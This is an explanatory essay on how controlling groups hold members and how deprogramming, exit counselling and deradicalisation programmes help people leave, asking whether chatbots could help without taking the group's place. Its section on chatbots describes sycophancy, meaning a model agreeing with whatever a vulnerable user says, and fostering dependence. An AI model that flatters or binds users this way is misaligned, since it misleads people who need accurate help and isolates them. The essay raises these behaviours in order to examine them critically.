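# Can conversational AI help people leave controlling groups without coming to control them?

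## What holds people in a controlling group, and how do they leave?

A controlling group keeps its members through isolation, fear, dependence and control of information. Some of these groups are religious, while others sell self-improvement courses, follow a political programme or prepare for violence. Newspapers and many former members call them cults, but many sociologists consider that word insulting and prefer "new religious movements". Strange beliefs do not make a group controlling, since people can hold them freely. In *Cults Today*, Lalich keeps the word "cult" but ties it to a power structure based on charismatic authority, with an ideology that is often religious but need not be. The related term "coercive control" means a sustained pattern of conduct that removes a person's freedom to decide, to see others or to leave, and it applies to couples and families as well as to groups.

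Relatives, counsellors and former members have tried for half a century to talk people out of controlling groups. Members can now also talk to a chatbot, in private and at any hour, about almost any group or doctrine. These conversations might loosen the group's hold on a member, but the chatbot might also take the group's place in that person's life. Judging either possibility requires some idea of what holds people in these groups.

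### How the hold works

Ruth, an invented example, is 26, new in town and working as a dental nurse when a colleague brings her to an evening meditation class. The people there are kind to her and remember what she told them last week. Within a year she lives in a house with eight other students, and within two she has left the surgery to work in the group's café for her board and a little cash. Her sister tells her the teacher is a fraud. The teacher says that sceptical relatives hold back a student's progress, so Ruth rings home less. Former students run a website about the teacher's finances, but her housemates call it the work of sick people, and anyone who read it would have to confess at the Thursday meeting. The teacher often mentions that a student who left last spring had a car accident.

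Each part of this arrangement makes the others harder to escape, even though no one is physically confined. If Ruth began to doubt the teacher, she would ordinarily talk it over with her sister, but they no longer discuss anything that matters. She could read the website, but she would then have to hide it or confess it. She has no savings, no job and nowhere else to sleep, so she can't go away for a month to think. And whenever she pictures leaving, she remembers the accident. She may live for years with a doubt that an outsider could settle in an afternoon, and she will probably take it for a fault in herself.

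In *Cult Formation* (1991), Lifton, a psychiatrist who studied the Chinese "thought reform" of the 1950s, calls that last step "doctrine over person". When experience and dogma conflict, members overrule their own experience and feel guilty for doubting. This is one of Lifton's eight criteria. The first is milieu control, in which leaders control all communication within an environment and even try to manage what members say to themselves. Leaders also stage events so that they seem spontaneous ("mystical manipulation"), demand a sharp division between pure and impure, and use guilt and shame in confession sessions. They present the dogma as science and load the language with slogans that settle every question in advance. Lifton perhaps gives the most weight to the "dispensing of existence", the idea that people outside the truth lack, usually in a metaphorical sense, the right to exist.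 A member who believes this may experience the threat of expulsion as a threat of extinction. Lifton also thought that a member's earlier self often lives on beside the new one, and that parts of it may return once the control of communication ends.

*The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (Hassan, 2020) covers similar ground with a long list of observable practices. Hassan left the Unification Church (the "Moonies") in 1976 after a deprogramming, an attempt to make a member renounce a group, often while holding them by force. BITE stands for behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Behaviour control includes controlling sleep and money and requiring permission for major decisions. Information control includes lying to recruits, keeping members away from critics and former members, and having members report on one another. Thought control includes black-and-white thinking and techniques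 for shutting off doubt. Emotional control includes guilt, alternating praise and blame, and "phobia indoctrination", teaching members to dread what will happen to them if they leave. Under the model, a group is more controlling if an observer finds more of these practices in it.

Hassan tested the model with a survey of 132 statements, which 1,044 people began. The model has four headings, but a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying many answers, produced only one, which Hassan named authoritarian control. The statements most closely tied to it concerned an "us vs. them" policy, a terrible fate for those who deviated, and the treatment of critical questions as rebellion. This fits Ruth's house, where the practices occur together, but it also suggests that the four letters are categories for sorting practices rather than four separate forces. About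 80% of the respondents were not current members, so most were describing their groups in hindsight.

The third account comes from a study of Heaven's Gate, a small American group. In March 1997, 39 members of the group killed themselves together in a California mansion. Lalich (2004), in *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool*, used interviews and the group's own documents to study how devoted people come to make decisions that look senseless from outside. Lalich describes four interlocking parts: a charismatic leader, a belief system that explains everything and prescribes a path to salvation, explicit rules, and the less visible pressure of living among fellow believers. Together they form a "self-sealing system", closed to evidence against it. Some members then close their own minds in the same way, until they cannot imagine life outside. Lalich calls this state bounded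 choice. Ruth still makes decisions every day, about the café menu or the next retreat, but every option she can imagine lies inside the group. If Lalich is right, the facts about the teacher's finances may not be enough for Ruth. She would also need to be able to imagine a life in which she could act on them.

### The quarrel over "brainwashing"

Many people call all of this brainwashing, a term sociologists of religion have attacked for decades. Richardson assembled the main charges in *A critique of brainwashing claims*. The research behind the idea was thin: Lifton had studied 40 people and described 11 of them in detail, and Edgar Schein, who also studied thought reform, had a sample of 15 American civilians. Even in the short term, they mostly saw compliance under pressure. Lifton himself called the term "far from precise". Richardson adds that converts to new religions were often seekers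 who went looking for a group in order to change themselves. He also argues that if recruiters had an irresistible technique, their groups ought to be large. More than 57,000 people joined The Family, formerly the Children of God, over 25 years, yet it had about 3,000 adult members when Richardson wrote.

Richardson also points out that the idea spares parents the thought that their son or daughter chose to join, gives former members an explanation for a decision they regret, and gives deprogrammers a defence. These benefits are a fair reason to be suspicious of the idea, but it may still be partly true.

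Richardson's claim that life in these groups is often therapeutic calls for caution because it rests on personality assessments of members. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?*, a recent survey of Italian psychologists, describes a pattern that could make such assessments misleading. Members may look well adjusted while the pressure to conform sustains them, but many report anxiety, depression or symptoms of trauma after they leave. Tests taken during and after membership can therefore give different results even when both are accurate.

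Interviews with former members have not settled the argument over brainwashing either. The sociologist Stuart Wright compared 45 people who had left three groups voluntarily with 45 who had stayed, and reported almost no accusations of brainwashing. Dole (1991), in a *Book Review* of Wright's monograph, objected that the groups themselves had provided access to participants, and that people who had never met an exit counsellor would be unlikely to use such vocabulary. (Exit counselling means voluntary conversations, usually arranged by the family, that help a member reconsider a group.) Among the quotations Wright had printed, Dole found one person recalling that "they tell you if you leave the movement you are spiritually dead". The quotation describes fear, whether or not the process behind it is called brainwashing. Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing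 Within the Discipline of Sociology*, attribute part of the stalemate to sociology itself. They argue that because the field has no universally accepted theories, political and ideological values influence how scholars respond when theories conflict.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different members in mind. Twist, in *How beliefs may come and go*, reports high turnover in most groups and calls "brainwashing" widely discredited, but allows it as a figure of speech for the gradual hardening of commitment among people who make a career of membership. In Hassan's survey, 71% of respondents had grown up in their group, and 59% had entered it by the age of four. The point about seekers doesn't apply to people who never chose to join. The survey is also a poor guide to recruits like Ruth, most of whom may drift away within months. Twist cautions would-be rescuers that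 cases of coercive control are relatively rare compared with stories of mind control. People who want to help do better to look for particular practices than to start from the label.

### Belief, dependence and conduct

What Ruth believes, whom she depends on and what she does all tie her to the group, and any of these can change without the others. Hassan describes members who no longer believe but stay because their family would stop speaking to them or because they earn their living from the group. Other people leave but keep the beliefs. The Open University's *How to get someone out of a cult* gives the example of the Free Zone, whose members practise L. Ron Hubbard's techniques outside the Church of Scientology. Dependence can also bring people back. In *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, a study of former conspiracy believers, one participant had watched other flat-earthers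 leave and then return, some for money and some, the participant guessed, out of loneliness.

Researchers on terrorism call two of these changes disengagement and deradicalisation. Disengagement means ceasing to take part in a group or its violence, whatever one still believes, while deradicalisation means giving up the extremist beliefs. At the Wilson Center, the psychologist John Horgan described the first as a change of behaviour and the second as a change of thinking. The two processes seem to be relatively independent, according to Griffith University's *When does someone radicalise and deradicalise?* (2020), and people can certainly disengage without deradicalising. Neither term covers dependence, since a person can give up both the meetings and the doctrine and still have nobody outside the group to rely on.

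### Why people leave

Asked how they had left, 39.9% of Hassan's respondents chose disillusion with being a member and 28.2% chose information on the Internet. Another 5.5% named a book, 6.9% the influence of outsiders, and 5.9% the influence of former members. Leaders had forced out 6.7%, and 5.4% had run away without telling anyone. Professional counselling was the least common answer, at 1.6%. About a third credited something they had found online or in a book, which offers some hope that a private source of information could help. However, each respondent appears in only one category, and disillusion usually has earlier causes, which may include a website or a worried relative.

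Coates (2013), in *Disaffiliation from a New Religious Movement*, examined how 23 former members of 11 groups described leaving. About half had left over fairly minor doubts, mostly about organisational changes or inconsistent teachings. They had managed these doubts privately and stayed committed until another way of seeing things or themselves became available. The rest described a clash between the group's demand for conformity and their own sense of autonomy, and left because they were stressed and worn out. These two kinds of leaver probably need different help. New ideas may be useful to the first, while the second may mainly need rest and a place to go.

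People can leave suddenly or gradually. Newcombe, in *Lessons from cults and sectarian groups*, describes people who leave after witnessing abuse, or after a leader asks them to do something they find wrong. Others leave gradually over years, and sometimes their behavior changes before their beliefs do, as when a member attends less and the belief fades afterwards.

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, screened more than 83,000 documents and coded 95 reports on disengagement and deradicalisation from violent extremism. People who leave extremist groups are invariably disillusioned with something, whether the leaders, the strategy or daily life, but disillusion alone is not enough. They also need an opportunity to leave safely and for good, such as a new career or a life with family, and it has to come from someone they trust, often a relative or friend. Burnout can also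 contribute, and becoming a parent can lead a militant to give up violence without giving up the ideology. Prison can help too, because it separates the person from the group and leaves time to think. The reviewers warn that most of the better studies rely on interviews, autobiographies and case studies, and that very few have a comparison group, so nobody can yet say how much each factor matters.

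Ruth may have known for a year that the teacher's accounts do not add up, but she leaves only when her sister has a spare room.

### What leaving costs

A spare room matters because the obstacles to leaving are often ordinary. The International Cultic Studies Association's checklist for people considering leaving, *Thinking about leaving a high-control group?* in ICSA Today, begins with having one's own phone or internet connection, identity papers, a little money and somewhere safe to sleep, even for one night. It then covers children, dependent visas and the risk of retaliation. Members of violent groups may face physical danger from former comrades, and CREST found that fear of this keeps some people in and could force others back.

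Leaving also gets harder with time. Ruth has given the group two years, her career and most of her friendships, and each further year makes it more painful to conclude that it was all a mistake. Newcombe stresses how humiliating it is to admit being wrong about major life decisions, which can keep people in a group despite serious misgivings. Leaving is easier when another member leaves at the same time or a relative is ready to welcome them.

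People who grew up in a controlling group can lose almost everyone they know when they leave. *Grieving the Living* is a study of six British former Jehovah's Witnesses, all of whom were being shunned by family and friends who had stayed. For *Living Between Two Different Worlds*, Björkmark, Nynäs and Koskinen (2021) interviewed 18 people in Finland who had left Jehovah's Witnesses, Laestadian, Pentecostal and other congregations. Fourteen had belonged since birth. Some still feared hell years after they had stopped attending, and one woman described herself as "marinated" in shame and fear since childhood. One person lost every friend at once after being expelled. Interviewees also described relief, joy and a sense of freedom. The researchers recruited mainly through a support organisation and looked for people who had found leaving hard, so the interviews show difficulties that people who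 leave can face, but not how common those difficulties are.

Just after leaving, people who have lost their friends, their routine and their explanation of the world are easy to recruit into another group. ICSA Today cites a study in which nearly a third of former members said that another such group had recruited them after they left the first. The checklist therefore suggests questions to ask of any new group or therapist, which also apply to a chatbot: whether it welcomes questions, whether it encourages independent thinking, and whether it uses guilt, shame or fear to keep people in line.

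### What a chatbot brings to this

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to give useful answers. People use them for coding, homework and advice about their marriages. A companion chatbot is one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, but a general-purpose chatbot also becomes a companion when somebody treats it as one.

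Many of these services have a memory that stores details from earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones. Ruth would not have to explain the teacher afresh each time. But the memory would also leave a record of her doubts on a phone that a housemate might pick up, and she would have a reason to stay with one service, since a new one would start with no history.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people often rate agreement highly. Suppose Ruth writes on Monday that the teacher saved her life, and on Thursday that the teacher is a monster. A sycophantic chatbot will agree both times, which will make her feel understood but won't help her reach her own judgement.

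### Four questions for any helper

Lifton, Hassan and Lalich disagree about how control works, but they describe enough of the same practices to form a short test for it. The test applies to a counsellor, a sister, a support group or a piece of software.

| Question | In Ruth's group | In a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Does it isolate her? | The teacher blames her sister for her slow progress | It runs down her friends and family, or fills the hours she would have spent with them |
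| Does it create dependence? | Her bed, food and work all come from the group | She cannot make a decision or get through an evening without it |
| Does it restrict information? | Former students' website is off limits | It discourages second opinions, or tells her only what she wants to hear |
| Does it punish leaving? | The teacher keeps retelling the story of the accident | It answers a goodbye with guilt, pleading or threats |

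The questions concern effects, so a chatbot can fail them even if nobody designed it to hold on to Ruth. A single yes does not prove control, since the practices in Hassan's model are cumulative. Dependence is the hardest of the four to judge, because nearly all help creates some of it. When Ruth moves into the spare room, she depends on her sister for a bed, money and probably most of her conversation. That dependence is not alarming in the first month, but it would be if her sister still managed her money after five years and had begun to choose her friends.

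## What did deprogramming and exit counselling teach about helping without coercing?

In the early 1970s many American parents saw an adult son or daughter drop out of university, stop seeing friends and give all their time to a new religious group. According to *Ethical Standards for Thought Reform Consultants* (Giambalvo, Kelly and colleagues, 1996), most of the therapists and clergy the parents consulted called it a phase or thought the parents overprotective. Ted Patrick, the community relations representative of Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, took the parents seriously. He had begun looking into these groups after the Children of God tried to convert his son and nephew. He concluded that the groups "programmed" people and that only force could undo it, and in 1971 he coined the word "deprogramming".

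### Rescue by force

Kent and Szimhart (2002), in *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming*, give the fullest account of what followed. Kent is a sociologist, and Szimhart is a former deprogrammer who gave up forcible cases in 1991. A forced deprogramming often began with relatives or hired helpers grabbing the member and driving them to a place prepared in advance. More commonly, according to Giambalvo and colleagues, the family stopped the member from leaving a house, a holiday cabin or a motel room. There the deprogrammer, usually with former members, spent days going through information the group had kept from its followers. Some deprogrammers mocked the leader or the member's beliefs, hoping to stir emotions they thought the group had deadened. Members who fought or tried to run were sometimes held down.

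Unlike Ruth's teacher, the deprogrammers locked people in. They also decided whom the member could see and what the member would hear, practices they condemned in the groups. They argued that a programmed person cannot choose freely, so a few days of confinement would restore the freedom the group had taken away. Juries sometimes sympathised. An Idaho jury acquitted Szimhart and a colleague, believing that they might have broken the law but had probably needed to.

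The defence has a serious weakness. If wanting to stay is a symptom of programming, nothing a member says can show that the deprogrammer is wrong, and the deprogrammer is free to continue until the member agrees. Lalich's term "self-sealing" also fits this reasoning.

It is hard to say how brutal deprogramming usually was, partly because the groups had reasons to exaggerate. In 1976 and 1977 a fake nine-page manual dedicated to Ted Patrick turned up in several countries. It recommended withholding food and sleep, forced nudity and sex with the captive. Later evidence linked the manual to Scientology, but the American Civil Liberties Union took it for genuine shortly before passing a resolution against deprogramming. Kent and Szimhart know of perhaps one academic study of an actual deprogramming, in which Dubrow-Eichel found a brief moment of coercion at the start and none in the rest of five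 days with a Hare Krishna member. But Patrick Ryan, who has done this kind of work since the 1980s, told Evans (2026) in *Cult mediation with Patrick Ryan and Joe Kelly* about a first meeting with about 50 deprogrammers. Ryan recalled that only three of those present, Ryan included, did not kidnap people.

### Why the force stopped

Between 1975 and 1977, American judges often granted conservatorships, orders that gave parents temporary legal control over an adult child whose health seemed to be in danger. A foundation in Tucson took more than 70 young people out of various groups in little more than a year, largely through conservatorships. Then, in *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), a California appeals court threw out several such orders and set strict conditions for new ones, and judges elsewhere became more careful. The New York legislature twice passed a bill that would have let parents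 remove a member from a group for psychiatric evaluation, but the governor vetoed it.

Abductions continued without the courts' backing. The case that did most to end them began in January 1991, when a mother hired the deprogrammer Rick Ross to work on her adult son, Jason Scott. The attempt failed. Ross eventually avoided conviction on criminal charges, but a prominent Scientologist's law firm encouraged Scott to bring a civil suit and represented him. The mother had got Ross's name from a contact person for the Cult Awareness Network, then the leading grassroots organisation for worried families. The network's board had barred its officers and staff from involuntary deprogramming in 1988, but the jury still held the network responsible, and it went bankrupt. Kent and Szimhart think this verdict almost certainly ended illegal deprogramming in North America.

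Practitioners disagree about how much conscience drove the move away from deprogramming. The Cult Education Institute's *Abusive Controlling Relationships* attributes it to legal threats and long litigation, and describes new job titles such as "thought reform consultant" as partly a way to avoid association with the old one. Giambalvo and colleagues also mention the ethical discomfort of parents and deprogrammers, and the success of conversations with members who had agreed to talk. Counsellors with degrees in psychology or social work had professional standing to lose. By the 1980s and 1990s, some members had belonged for decades, so a quick intervention was less likely to work on them.

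Force also helped the groups it was meant to weaken. Leaders had told members to expect persecution, and a deprogramming proved them right. A member who escaped from one could return to the group as a hero. Anthony, in *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy*, written at the start of the 1980s, adds that many converts who might have kept talking to their families avoided them for fear of abduction. Each kidnapping therefore made it harder for other families to stay in contact, including those who would never have tried abduction.

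### A voluntary intervention, step by step

Suppose Ruth's sister had rung an exit counsellor during Ruth's second year in the house. The counsellor would begin by asking how Ruth had changed since she joined. In the approach that Kent and Szimhart describe, a family is ethically justified in intervening only if the member has changed destructively. If nobody could show that the group was harming Ruth, the counsellor would not proceed.

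Family preparation comes next, and it may take two days or more. The counsellor teaches the relatives about the group's history, vocabulary and methods of influence, and may suggest family counselling if they communicate badly. The relatives also learn what not to say. In *5 Phrases That Push Cult Members Deeper In*, Hassan (2025) recalls his sister telling him that his group was a cult and had brainwashed its members. He wanted to run, because she seemed to be the persecutor his leaders had warned about. Ruth's sister made much the same mistake when she called the teacher a fraud.

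Somebody then has to get Ruth to talk to the counsellor, and practitioners do this in three ways. In an overt meeting, Ruth knows who the counsellor is and agrees beforehand. In a surprise meeting, the family announces the plan and the counsellor arrives shortly afterwards. In a covert one, the counsellor "casually" meets Ruth at a social event and steers the conversation towards the group. Kent and Szimhart count all of these as voluntary because Ruth can end the discussion whenever she likes. That seems right for the overt meeting and defensible for the surprise. It is much less convincing for the covert one, since Ruth can't refuse an intervention that she doesn't know is happening. (A similar problem arises if someone else can read a member's conversations with a chatbot.)

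If Ruth agrees, the talks may last three or four days. The counsellor presents her membership as a problem the whole family shares and offers to review information that might help them all, such as internal documents, books, videos and press reports. People are often defensive at first, but later they tend to ask questions, admit doubts they had suppressed and give examples of their own. Ruth could voice doubts in her sister's kitchen that she would have had to confess on Thursday. A former member often joins the team to answer questions about the leader and to show, by being healthy, that leaving does not bring disaster. Ruth keeps thinking about the car accident, so meeting such a person may help her more than any document.

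Families also plan for what to do if the member gets angry and gets up to leave. CultNews' *Schenzhen International Symposium on Cultic Studies 2010* calls one of the relatives' main tasks "anchoring", because a member who will not stay for a stranger may stay out of respect for them. This is pressure, although of a kind common in families. Whether it becomes coercion depends a good deal on practical details, such as whether the meeting takes place in a remote cabin and who has the car keys. Under the 1996 ethical standards, a consultant must end the consultation at once if anyone prevents the person from leaving. If Ruth hears everything and goes back to the house, the team accepts her decision.

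Exit counselling continues if she decides to leave. Some people spend one to three weeks in a residential centre with counsellors and other former members. Many go through a period of "floating", when they drift between their old and new ways of thinking and miss the security of the group. They could easily come to depend on the consultant at this stage. Under the standards, consultants must encourage clients to direct their own lives, and must not make decisions for them or leave them dependent.

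The counsellors wrote these standards themselves, after critics had given them reason to. In 1992, William Alnor and the sociologist Ronald Enroth complained in the Christian Research Institute Journal that the trade was secretive, that its ethical rules were almost never enforced, that some practitioners still took part in kidnappings, and that fees above $20,000 a case were not unusual. The article started a heated dispute over its facts and methods. Ten years later, Szimhart estimated that most exit counsellors charged less than $1,000 a day. Even at that rate, several days' work by a team might cost more than a dental nurse's family could afford.

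### Ryan and Kelly's slow method

Ryan and Joseph Kelly, two of the four people who drew up the standards, now do rather different work. Both taught Transcendental Meditation (TM) in the 1970s and 1980s, left, and sued the organisation for negligence and fraud. Kelly then followed another guru for five years, and left when he had money and housing troubles and realised the guru would not help. Neves (2025), in *How do the pros get someone to leave a cult?*, reports that fewer than ten people in the United States do anything like their work. Their service, Cult Mediation, starts with a free half-hour call. A full assessment costs $2,500, and after that they charge $250 an hour.

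Ryan and Kelly work mostly with the family, over months or years, and meet the member only occasionally. They ask relatives to find 50 things they can appreciate about the group before they criticise any of it. Ryan compares this to a guest looking at a painting in someone's house. The owner will listen to criticism from a guest who sees something to like in the painting, but not from one who begins by calling it ugly. Lalich, who worked on a couple of cases with them in the 1990s, told Neves that 50 seemed a bit extreme and that she could never have found so many in her own former group, but she agreed that families need to tone down their rhetoric. Kelly thinks it unrealistic to expect anyone to "snap out of it" in three days, roughly the time the standard intervention allows.

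One of their cases shows how skilful this method can be and why it is troubling. A woman from a strict Catholic family had joined an eastern religious group, given it thousands of dollars and quit her job, and her marriage was failing. Ryan and Kelly decided that she would not listen to her husband because she saw him as dogmatic but not spiritual. So Ryan asked a Jesuit priest, an old friend of Kelly's, to befriend the husband. The husband began texting her that he would be late because he was seeing his priest friend. After some months she grew curious and came along to the parish, where Ryan had planned a tour that passed the library's shelves on eastern religion. The priest started coming to barbecues, and she began to talk to her husband about the good and bad sides of the group. When she first complained about it, Ryan told the husband not to push. At the third low point, when she was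 exhausted and miserable, Ryan gave him one line to say, "You gave it a good shot," and she asked him to help fetch her things.

The case took five years. By Ryan's account, she was sleeping only a few hours a night and working for a guru accused of sexual misconduct. Nobody held her or lied to her about the group, and she knew that her husband had consulted the two men. But she did not know that they had arranged her friendship with the priest, which she thought had come about by chance. The parish tour comes uncomfortably close to what Lifton called "mystical manipulation", the staging of events so that they seem spontaneous.

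The method also seems hard to reconcile with *Ethical Standards for Thought Reform Consultants*, which describes consultation as a "respectful dialogue in an open environment". One technical answer is that, under the standards, the client is whoever asked for help until the intervention begins, and only then does the member become the primary client. But that would leave the member without protection during the years when this method is used. Lalich disliked intervention work partly because of the way it interfered with people's lives. Ryan concedes that it can look like meddling, and says that psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers provide oversight.

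The patience is easier to admire in another case. In the 1990s, Ryan and Kelly were advising a man whose niece belonged to an Australian group. The group's leader was on trial for crimes connected with it, and they told the man that his niece would cut him off if he testified. He testified, and she disappeared, afraid that the family would kidnap or deprogram her. In the 2010s, on Ryan and Kelly's advice, the family set up a social media account and posted news of births and weddings. Nearly 30 years after the case began, she read that her grandfather was getting old and rang to say she wanted to see him before he died. The family's posts contained no arguments, but they had made it easy for her to come back.

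Neves could not interview any former clients, so these stories rest mainly on Ryan and Kelly's accounts. Colleagues confirmed that they had seen the method used, and in the cases that had reached court, the testimony matched those accounts.

### The outcome studies

Exit counsellors generally believe that voluntary methods work at least as well as force. Giambalvo and colleagues write that this had become clear to many people by the mid-1980s, and *Wounded Faith* offers families similar advice. The belief may well be right, but the studies supporting it are old and weak.

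The most commonly cited success rate for deprogramming, 63%, comes from a questionnaire that the psychologist Michael Langone printed in 1982 in a newspaper for people concerned about cults. An estimated 1,500 parents of members received the paper, and 94 replied. Their children included 62 who had been forcibly deprogrammed, over 8.5 days on average. Afterwards 39 stayed out and 23 went back. Six of those 23, about a quarter, later left of their own accord, so 45 of the 62 were eventually out. Kent and Szimhart put the later leavers at 9% of those who returned, but six is 9% of all the children in the survey who had left a group. Ten of the 62 cases ended in lawsuits.

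A small American counselling network published the other success rate. It recorded 19 cases between October 1983 and October 1984. Its staff could establish the outcome in 15 and judged ten of those successful or probably successful, which is 67%, or 53% if the unknown outcomes are included in the total. A later summary gives 67% of 17 cases. Success usually meant leaving the group and rethinking one's life, but it could also mean getting treatment for a more urgent problem, such as drug abuse. Some clients had exit counselling, some had long-term therapy, and in a few cases the family went elsewhere for a deprogramming. One woman had a voluntary deprogramming from est, a self-improvement course. Her boyfriend, who was also in est, gave her an engagement ring immediately afterwards, and she stayed in est.

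For *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, Ungerleider and Wellisch (1979) interviewed and tested 50 members and former members who had contacted them about deprogramming. They included members who feared deprogramming, people who had returned to their group after it, people who had left after it, and people who had left without it. These four categories of people differed in how long they had belonged, how they saw deprogramming and how strongly they had resisted it. The researchers found no insanity or mental illness in the legal sense. This counts against asking a court to treat members as incapable of deciding, but it doesn't show whether deprogramming works.

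Kent and Szimhart quote the most favourable result for deprogramming, which comes from a survey of more than 400 former members of 48 groups by the writers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman. People who had been deprogrammed reported needing 14 months to recover, compared with 24 months for the others. But a survey of former members leaves out everyone who went back to their group. The people who left on their own may also have differed in many other ways, such as having no family willing to pay for help and take them in.

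Ruth's sister can't learn from these numbers whether an intervention would work. The samples are small and mostly self-selected. Parents, who had often arranged the deprogramming, judged the outcomes in Langone's survey, and the counsellors judged them in the clinic's series. Most importantly, nobody followed similar members whom no one had tried to rescue, and many members leave without help. Ryan told Evans that the sociologist Eileen Barker had studied about 1,100 people who went through Unification Church training. Only 10% stayed on afterwards, and half of those left within a year. Ryan interprets the research as a whole to mean that about 90% of people who join alternative groups eventually leave by choice, though that could be after a month or after 50 years.

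To judge deprogramming, we need to know how many of 62 members similar to those in Langone's survey would have left over the same period without intervention. If 40 would have left, deprogramming achieved nothing, but if only ten would have, it was very effective. Barker's figures can't settle which is closer to the truth, because parents probably hired deprogrammers for children who had already stayed longer than most recruits do. Langone saw the problem and suggested that some successes might have come from reawakened family feeling or from reaching a person who was about to leave anyway.

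### Who may decide that a tie should be loosened?

The people who pay for an intervention are rarely neutral. In the priest's case, a strict Catholic family worried about a woman's devotion to an eastern religion, but a neighbour with no religion might have found both faiths demanding. Critics of deprogramming raised this objection from the start, arguing that if outsiders may act against an unpopular religion because they consider it coercive, religious freedom protects only the religions that outsiders like.

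In Anthony's critical account, the law professor Richard Delgado replied that freedom of religion presupposes freedom of thought, so it cannot protect a group that destroys its members' ability to think. Delgado proposed letting a judge order 30 days' confinement for deprogramming after a hearing at which the member need not be represented. Anthony objected that Delgado relied on a minority of scholars, along with journalists and worried relatives, to decide which groups brainwash, and that authoritarian groups accounted for a very small share of the people in new religions. Anthony added that even a sound classification of groups would not settle an individual case, because a movement that harms most people may help some, and one that helps most may harm some. Anthony did accept that a few groups were dangerous, and that some recruited by deception and controlled what members could learn.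 But Anthony argued that any new law would have to target unmistakably harmful practices and apply equally to conventional churches, and that most proposals failed that test. Anthony thought public support would do more good if it went to research and research-based counselling.

Anthony also suspected that deprogramming replaced one tie with another. People who learn only that a group brainwashed them do not learn why it appealed to them. Anthony expected them to drift into a similar group or into the campaign against cults, which in some ways resembled the sects they had left. The evidence for this is not strong, since people who are angry with a group are more likely to seek out its critics in the first place. But some rescuers did want members to adopt particular beliefs. Alnor and Enroth complained that certain evangelical exit counsellors thought it unethical to guide members towards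 correct biblical doctrine. Anthony proposed voluntary counselling without an ideology, in which a relationship with a therapist would for a time provide the security that the group had given. The relationship would have to end, or the therapist would become another authority.

Present-day counsellors answer the religious objection by saying that they look at conduct and harm and leave belief alone. Kelly told Evans that they try not to label groups. They ask what is happening between one person and one group at a particular time, and whether the relationship has become one of dependency and control. Ryan points out that the ten million people who have learned TM are not all in a cult. Focusing on conduct and harm works well when the harm is lost sleep or a ban on seeing one's family. It works less well when a member gives away her savings, because a relative may see exploitation where she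 sees devotion, and they can't settle who is right by consulting a list of practices.

Police and courts have to decide about crimes and about children, whatever the family or the group believes. Ruth's sister can say she is worried, ask a counsellor for advice or offer a bed without anyone's permission. But Ruth should decide whether to loosen the tie, even though the house has restricted what she knows and made her afraid. Because of those restrictions, she should be offered more information and somewhere safe to think about it. She should also be told who is offering it and why, since she already lives with one person who arranges her life without explaining how.

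## Do deradicalisation programmes work, and what do they offer besides argument?

Ruth's sister could hire an exit counsellor, who would mostly offer conversation and advice. People leaving a neo-Nazi or jihadist group often need more than that, because they may have a criminal record, few friends outside the group and former comrades who want to punish them. Governments and charities in many countries run what they call deradicalisation programmes, although some aim only at disengagement, not a change of belief.

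### What a programme delivers

Most programmes include some argument about ideology or theology, but it is rarely all they offer. A short guide from CREST also lists mentoring, help into work and education, and social and psychological support. Some programmes work with the client's family or help with housing. Much of this replaces what the group used to supply. A mentor is someone to ring on a bad evening, when the client might otherwise ring an old comrade. A job brings in money, fills the day and introduces the client to people outside the group. Ruth could not get housing or a job from an argument about the teacher's accounts, even if it changed her mind.

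A 19-year-old who joined a movement for companionship needs a different plan from a 40-year-old who wrote its pamphlets. Many programmes therefore use case management, which is already common in social work, prisons and health care. Staff assess the client, write a plan, carry it out, monitor changes and eventually close the case, as Lewis, Marsden and colleagues describe in *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (2024).

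### Leaving with EXIT-Deutschland

EXIT-Deutschland, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, has helped people leave the extreme right since 2000 and also takes clients from Islamist and other extremist groups. The idea came from the case of Ingo Hasselbach, a neo-Nazi leader who wanted to quit in 1993, when Germany had no professional service for people like him. *Ausstieg aus dem Extremismus* (Krause and Wagner, 2023) gives the organisation's own account of how it works.

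The client has to make the first contact, by phone, email or letter, but EXIT tries to encourage it. It arranges for former neo-Nazis to speak in public and in schools, partly because people still in the movement know the speakers and may begin to doubt when they see that someone has left. Once a person gets in touch, staff check who they are and whether their wish to leave is plausible.

Safety comes before almost everything else. Extremist groups threaten defectors and their relatives, and some organise searches for them, although the groups say in public that anyone may leave unharmed. The danger depends on the group and on how important the client was in it. Some clients have to move to another part of Germany, where new officials must handle their case, and careless handling of personal data can put them at risk again. When a mother leaves with her children, the group may regard it as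 a crime against the race, and a father who is still a member may have custody or visiting rights that keep the family tied to the movement. In December 2012 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court criticised how the authorities handled such dangers.

Staff then help the client find new work, training and social contacts. They also review the client's life and question the ideology, because EXIT considers an exit complete only when the person has overcome the beliefs behind their earlier actions, not just left a party or given up violence. The process usually takes one to three years, sometimes longer. EXIT takes on 30 to 40 new cases a year, about half of them people between their mid-20s and 30.

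EXIT discusses each step with its clients, but they decide what to do, and it acts only on their instructions unless the law requires it to report a crime. It expects honesty in return and sometimes stops working with people who are not serious about leaving. EXIT is much more open than Ryan and Kelly were when they sent a priest to befriend a woman's husband, because its clients know who is helping them and why. But this arrangement also means that EXIT can do little for people who have not yet begun to doubt, except through its publicity and its advice to relatives. It tells relatives how to maintain even slight contact, since they may be the only outsiders the person still talks to.

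By its own count, EXIT supported 902 exits in 22 years, and only 17 cases ended because the client gave up or the staff stopped the work. Krause and Wagner add that nobody whose exit succeeded has returned to politically motivated crime. These figures are less informative than they look. If success means having overcome the ideology, a client who returned to political crime would probably not count as a success. EXIT also counts only people who have already begun to doubt, made the first call and passed a check on their motives. Many might have left without help, though perhaps more slowly or in greater danger.

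### Former members as mentors

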